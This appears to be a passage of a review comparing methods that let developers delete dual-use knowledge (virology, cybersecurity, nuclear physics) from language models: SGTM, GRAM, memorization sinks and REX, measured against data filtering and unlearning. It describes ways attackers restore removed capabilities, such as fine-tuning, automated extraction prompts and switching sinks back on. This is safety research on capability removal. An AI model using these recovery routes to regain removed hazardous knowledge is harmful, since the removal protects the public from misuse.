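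The objection fits the strict masking experiment well but is too strong for the later methods. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, nine tenths of the non-biology articles updated the entire network. In GRAM, auxiliary spread lets the core learn from a chosen share of the auxiliary data, so a developer can recover some joint learning by accepting weaker isolation.

Sinks instead rely on later data to overwrite what the shared neurons have learned about any one source. Each sink is off most of the time, so the rest of the network cannot learn to depend on it. *Memorization Sinks* reports that this method kept the benefits of repeated data in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. With the sinks deleted, these models predicted new stories at least about as well as models that had seen each story only once. Deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated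 and new stories, so some memorization may have stayed in the shared neurons.

In GRAM at a core robustness of 1, some module is always on during training, and the core came to need one. Some sinks are likewise on for every training sequence, yet deleting all the sinks from the small model left its loss on new stories comparable to that of standard training. This may be because many small, changing groups of sinks are harder to depend on than four fixed modules. The two results may also differ less than they appear to, because a difference in loss too small to stand out on a graph can look large as a compute ratio.

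Shilov and colleagues have some evidence that blocking improves isolation. They tested a weaker version of their method in which biology articles could also update all the attention weights and the outgoing weights of the MLPs. They consider this version close to memorization sinks. It had a lower final loss on retain subjects than the full method, as Ghosal and colleagues would predict. But at any given retain loss it had forgotten less biology, and its trade-off between retaining and forgetting was also worse than that of data filtering. This is not really a test of sinks, though, because the version still blocked some gradients and used one fixed set of neurons for all of biology, instead of the example-specific masks that protect sinks from being overwritten.

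The same paper also shows that blocking makes the intact model worse at biology. Before deletion, the fully masked model was only as good at biology as a standard model that had used 15 percent of the computation. The small designated part had to learn nearly everything specific to biology. When the researchers relaxed the block, the intact model became much better at biology with little harm to its performance in other subjects, and deletion still caused strong forgetting. A partial block may therefore be better for a vetted laboratory that needs the biology.

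GRAM with an auxiliary spread of 1 comes closest to testing whether isolation is possible without blocking. At this setting, nothing stops the core from learning the auxiliary topics, and the only protection is that training on other stories may overwrite them. This protection was not enough, since the forgotten topics scored 0.89 after deletion, compared with 0.78 for the filtered models. However, each module was only about a tenth as wide as the core, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' Wikipedia models have 16 times as many sinks as shared neurons. A larger module might have taken up more of each topic.

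The groups also want to remove different things. Ghosal and colleagues want a model to forget single articles, so it suits them that shared neurons keep what many articles have in common. But someone removing virology most needs to remove the knowledge shared by articles on virology.

Giving a whole subject one set of sinks, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, might solve this without blocking. With those sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained without the books, and it relearned them about as fast as the other model learned them. But for this test, the researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar other topic instead of deleting the whole pool, so the shared neurons did not have to work without sinks. Seven novels with their own characters and place names are also easier to separate from other text than a science that shares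 its vocabulary with medicine. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues compared these sinks with GRAM on the same task.

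## How close does deletion come to never having learned the capability?

After a deletion, other components may still contain a copy of the capability or most of the machinery for it. Even then, the network's loss on virology can look the same as that of a model trained on filtered data, so researchers combine several measures.

### From loss to training time

To calculate compute ratios, Roland and colleagues train a standard model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit a curve to the results:

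L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α).

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that they fit to the data. Solving for s gives the step at which the standard model reached any given loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio of another model on the same subject is then

CR = s(that model's loss) / s(the standard model's final loss).

Suppose A = 7.54, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and the standard model trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a loss of 3.00. A model with a loss of 3.22 has a ratio of about 0.5, because the standard model reaches that loss after roughly 5,000 steps. A loss of 3.45 gives a ratio of about 0.25.

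Even perfect removal would not bring the ratio to zero. In the experiment on children's stories, the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, presumably because they had learned English and the usual structure of a story from the other stories. The table compares several methods with that standard. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) here means training a model on the core data only, freezing it, and then training a small set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on forget data.

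| Method | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

DEMix has by far the lowest score on forgotten topics, but only because it performs poorly on everything. MaxEnt keeps its core performance and seems to have forgotten a little, but brief fine-tuning restores its performance on forgotten topics almost to the level of the standard model. GRAM's scores stay within about 0.02 of filtering's in every column.

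One story opening has a boy wake before dawn to a strange whirring outside. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

### Leakage

Some forget data will always lack labels, and Shilov and colleagues wanted to know how much a network learns from them outside its designated components. They trained standard models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which told them how much Spanish it takes to reach a given loss. They then defined

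leakage = (Spanish tokens that give a standard model the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run).

In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. Filtering has 100 percent leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns from unlabelled Spanish just as a standard model would.

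Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent in this 64-million-weight model as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million weights. If the trend continued, larger models would tolerate labelling errors better, whereas filtering may well need more accurate labels as models grow. But an eightfold range of very small models is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Spanish is also an easy case because it shares few words with English.

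### What a high loss consists of

The vocabulary in these experiments has 50,257 tokens, so guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 10.8. A damaged network's loss can be even higher if it assigns almost no probability to any Spanish word. A crude correction could then undo much of what looks like thorough forgetting.

Shilov and colleagues therefore calibrate their models before measuring the loss. They add one adjustable number per token to the model's final scores and train these numbers on both forget and retain data, weighting the retain data 100 times as heavily. This can make "gato" more likely everywhere, but it can't teach the model where the word belongs. They calibrated the filtered models too. They skipped calibration for the leakage measurements to make models of different sizes easier to compare, so some of the forgetting in those runs may be shallow and the true leakage somewhat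 higher.

Average loss can also mislead because it doesn't show how losses are distributed across tokens. A mean of 3.6 over 100 tokens could come from every token having a loss of 3.6, or from 95 having a loss of 3 and five having a loss of 15. Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses of individual biology tokens in their Wikipedia model and found a general shift towards moderately higher values rather than a few extreme ones.

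Roland and colleagues found that the increase within single sentences was concentrated in a few words. In a sentence on nuclear fission, deleting the nuclear module made "fission" and "scission" much harder to predict and left ordinary words almost unchanged. Filtering had a similar effect. The two findings are compatible because a subject can have a large vocabulary even if any one sentence uses only a few of its words. But the researchers chose these sentences as illustrations.

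### What relearning speed can show

A capability that an unlearning method has only suppressed usually comes back quickly under fine-tuning, as it did with MaxEnt. However, a recent experiment shows why a slow return doesn't imply that the capability was absent.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, after removing the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20 percent of the text. They also suppressed medicine in some models by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the removed text harder to predict. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model trained on all the web pages.

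| Method, largest model | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering of single medical words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed 20 times as much text to relearn as the filtered one, although neither had trained normally on the removed documents. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether it knew less medicine or had organised its knowledge in a way that slowed relearning. A model can therefore relearn more slowly than one that never saw the data. This makes relearning at the same speed as the filtered model better evidence of clean removal than relearning more slowly, though a developer who only wants to slow down attackers may prefer the slower model.

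Absolute numbers are hard to compare between studies. The filtered model in *DETER* caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed at least 85 million. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model in *DETER* was easier to match. It had learned medicine from web pages, so a little training on PubMed's style was enough to match it on PubMed. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of biology article that the test used. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that made each attack fastest.

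### Biology in a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which 3.7 percent came from biology articles. They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain a good deal of biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

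The table gives the share of a standard model's computation that would produce the same loss. Unlike Roland and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues calculated this share from a curve through four fully trained models of different sizes, so the two papers' shares are not directly comparable.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
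| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM, after deletion | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM removed at least as much biology knowledge as either filter did, but standard training could have matched the resulting model's general performance with 5 percent less computation (the paper also gives this figure as 6 percent). SGTM trails the weakly filtered model by more, because filtering frees training steps for other subjects, which raises that model's general knowledge score to 1.10.

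The middle column is harder to judge. SGTM did much worse than the weak filter on neighbouring subjects, which could mean either damage or thorough removal, since a model without biology should also be worse at medicine. These experiments didn't include the ideal comparison, a model trained on medical articles with every biological passage removed. Filtering single words, as Glarou and Jaggi did for medicine, would come closer, though Roland and colleagues warn that some overlap may still be impossible to undo.

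The relearning test fine-tuned every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step.

| Model | Steps to regain the standard model's biology loss | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so regaining the capability after SGTM took about two thirds as many. An attacker with that much text has little need for any biology knowledge left in the model.

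SGTM could have resisted relearning partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier training checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its loss on general knowledge. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, and the two curves met only later. The researchers take this early drop as a sign that deletion removed some of the biology only superficially.

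They repeated the removal, but not the relearning test, with articles on the military and warfare. Removal again produced more forgetting than filtering did at any given level of retained performance.

Whether this is worth 5 percent of a training run depends on how accurate the labels are. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8 percent of the training data. They also simulated classifiers of varying quality for the bilingual model. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all the Spanish text, but in most cases SGTM had a higher loss on English.

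A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* anticipated this trade-off, expecting leading laboratories to prefer filtering because gradient routing reduces performance. The commenter also knew of no relearning tests for gradient routing comparable to those for filtered models. The Wikipedia experiment provides such a test and confirms the loss of performance.

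A model that has never learned virology may still be able to use a virology paper that someone pastes into the prompt. Filtering and deletion share this weakness, and relearning tests don't measure it. Earlier work found it in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM. They regard removal as one layer of protection among several.

### Four dual-use subjects in one model

Stories and encyclopaedia articles are only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues came closer to the real problem by training an 800-million-weight model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25 percent of the data. The general scientific papers were in the same format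 as the virology text, so that a higher loss on virology would reflect missing knowledge of virology, not unfamiliarity with the layout of a paper.

The researchers compared five configurations, one with no special subject and one for each of the four special subjects. Filtering needs five training runs to produce them and GRAM needs one, but the two methods did about equally well on core, retained and forgotten subjects. To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens per forgotten subject for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and MaxEnt mostly did not.

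The 0.5 million tokens represent an attacker with little data, since they are 1.3 percent of what the full model was trained on for each subject. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover part of a capability if given much more text or computation.

### Larger models

The experiment was repeated at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with training data increased in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As models grew, the compute ratio for forgotten subjects fell, both before and after relearning, while core performance stayed near that of the standard model.

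The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, including virology papers, so leaving those papers out makes little difference to them. Larger models learn more that is specific to virology, and a model trained without those papers can't learn that from other text.

The improvement in the relearning test also comes, less encouragingly, from giving the attacker about 0.5 million tokens per subject regardless of model size. That was about a fifth of the virology in the smallest model's training data, but about 0.2 percent of the virology in the largest model's. An attacker whose data grew with the model might do as well against a large model as against a small one.

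The compute ratio compares each model with a standard model of the same size, and standard models also improve with size. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that large models are safer in absolute terms. In a post accompanying the paper, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the forgotten capabilities than smaller ones.

GRAM's agreement with filtering is best supported up to 800 million weights, where the researchers ran everything three times. They did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion weights, and GRAM's score on retained virology was unexpectedly high at 5 billion. They attribute the high score to a change in how they combined batches. In smaller models, they had oversampled the special subjects to offset a weakness of the old procedure, and they did not reduce the oversampling when they switched to the new one.

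### Where LoRA does as well, and where it doesn't

LoRA matched GRAM on almost everything in the 800-million-weight experiment and followed filtering as closely as GRAM did across model sizes. It is also simpler, because nothing dangerous can leak into the base model if it never sees dangerous text. These results give a developer little reason to prefer GRAM if the labels are complete and only one special subject is needed at a time.

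The type of added component does not seem to matter much. When Roland and colleagues used low-rank weights in GRAM and small MLPs in the fine-tuning method, each training procedure gave about the same results as before. They also warn that their setting favours LoRA, since each subject had little data and the models saw it only briefly. Low-rank weights may be too small to absorb a subject with much more text.

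Switching on several subjects at once did not harm GRAM's performance on virology, whereas adding four sets of LoRA weights made the model worse at everything. Four GRAM modules therefore give 16 usable configurations from one training run. When the researchers increased the number of removable topics in the children's stories from 4 to 20, retained topics stayed around 0.9. Forgotten topics rose slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.74, as each module had less data to learn from.

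### Half of the labels missing

Roland and colleagues found a larger difference when they hid half of the labels, this time using models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as core data, while GRAM trained on it with every module active.

| Method | Core | Forgotten subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 |

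The researchers attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but have not confirmed this directly. To get good results, they had to shrink each module to 1.25 percent of the size of a standard MLP, from 10 percent in the main experiment.

They hid the labels at random, but a real classifier makes errors that follow a pattern. It might recognise papers on influenza and miss nearly everything on a less familiar virus. Their post lists such errors as an open question.

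In the two-unit model of gradient routing, a higher average loss after deletion can hide facts that the model retains. If half of the labels are missing at random, deletion raises the loss on every fact to 0.44. If the classifier instead labels every example of half of the facts and no example of the rest, deletion removes the labeled facts completely, for a loss of 1. The ordinary unit still holds half of every missed fact, so the loss on those is only 0.25. The average loss is 0.63, so deletion looks more effective than with random errors, although the model retains more about the less familiar virus.

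This ignores related facts, which might draw the missed ones into the designated unit. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring. Its labels came from a real classifier that gave each article a single topic, so the biology in medical articles never had a biology label, yet SGTM still removed more biology than the weak filter. But this result is also an average, so it doesn't show whether some branch of biology survived.

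### Single articles and seven novels

Ghosal and colleagues have the most direct comparison with never having learned something, because they removed individual articles from a billion-weight Wikipedia model and compared it with a model retrained without them. They sorted the facts in their fill-in-the-blank questions into three groups:

- *Shared facts* appear in several articles.
- *Unique facts* appear in one article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
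- *Inferred facts* also appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, from general knowledge or from a similar article.

A good removal should affect only the unique facts. Blocking an article's sinks did this, and on all three groups of facts the results broadly matched those of retraining. Some facts found in only one article survived its removal because the model could still infer them, so their survival does not indicate a failure.

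Gradient ascent and NPO (negative preference optimization), two unlearning methods that fine-tune a finished model to make the target text less likely, did much worse. They damaged the model's knowledge of shared facts roughly as fast as they removed its knowledge of facts specific to the article.

With its Harry Potter sinks off, the NULLs model answered questions about the books no better than a model trained on the same web text but not the books. Given the opening words of the first novel, it continued with text about a meeting of independent colleges, but mentioned Hogwarts when the sinks were on. The NULLs model averaged 56.0 percent on four general tests, compared with 55.5 percent for a standard model.

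The researchers also attacked the NULLs model in two ways. They first ran an automated search for short prompts that make a model reproduce passages from the books, then divided the length of the reproduced passage by the length of the shortest prompt that worked. A 20-token prompt that elicits 60 tokens, for example, scores 3. The NULLs model scored about the same as the model trained without the books. The second attack was the relearning test, in which the two models again behaved alike, while fewer than 10 steps of fine-tuning undid NPO.

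These are close matches, but someone who has the weights and knows the source's identifier can switch blocked sinks back on. The result therefore applies to a model that its developer runs, or to one whose sinks the developer set to zero before release. Removing the books also doesn't remove everything about Harry Potter, since web text can mention him.

### Test scores and further training

Most of this evidence comes from measuring how well models predict text. A model could get worse at predicting virology papers and still answer the one question that would enable harm, or predict them fairly well and be unable to help with anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) lists the reliance on text prediction as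 a limitation of GRAM.

Commercial models also go through a good deal of training after they learn to predict text, including training to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules. Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for sinks.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* bears on both problems and uses much larger models, though these had already learned the hazardous knowledge at the start. Its method, REX, trains a mixture-of-experts model to send hazardous text to extra experts that can be removed. After deleting these experts, the researchers apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the network to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remains. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing would score 25 percent. "Further training" is 250 million tokens of ordinary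 instruction data, excluding the life sciences.

| Model | Original | REX | REX after further training | RMU alone | RMU alone after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

Removal with REX lasted much better than with RMU alone, but training on instruction data without any biology still restored nearly half of what Intern-S2 had lost. The models also lost related knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent, and across the three models more than half of the drop came from ten biology and health subjects.

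REX also had an advantage that it would not have if an outsider did the fine-tuning. The researchers put the removable experts back before the further training and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge returned. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version trains it without those experts.

These results can't show how close the models came to never having learned the material, because there is no version of Qwen3.5 trained without hazardous biology to compare them with. That comparison exists for SGTM, GRAM and NULLs, but only in models with at most 5 billion weights. No independent group appears to have repeated those comparisons. Glarou and Jaggi list a test against SGTM as future work.
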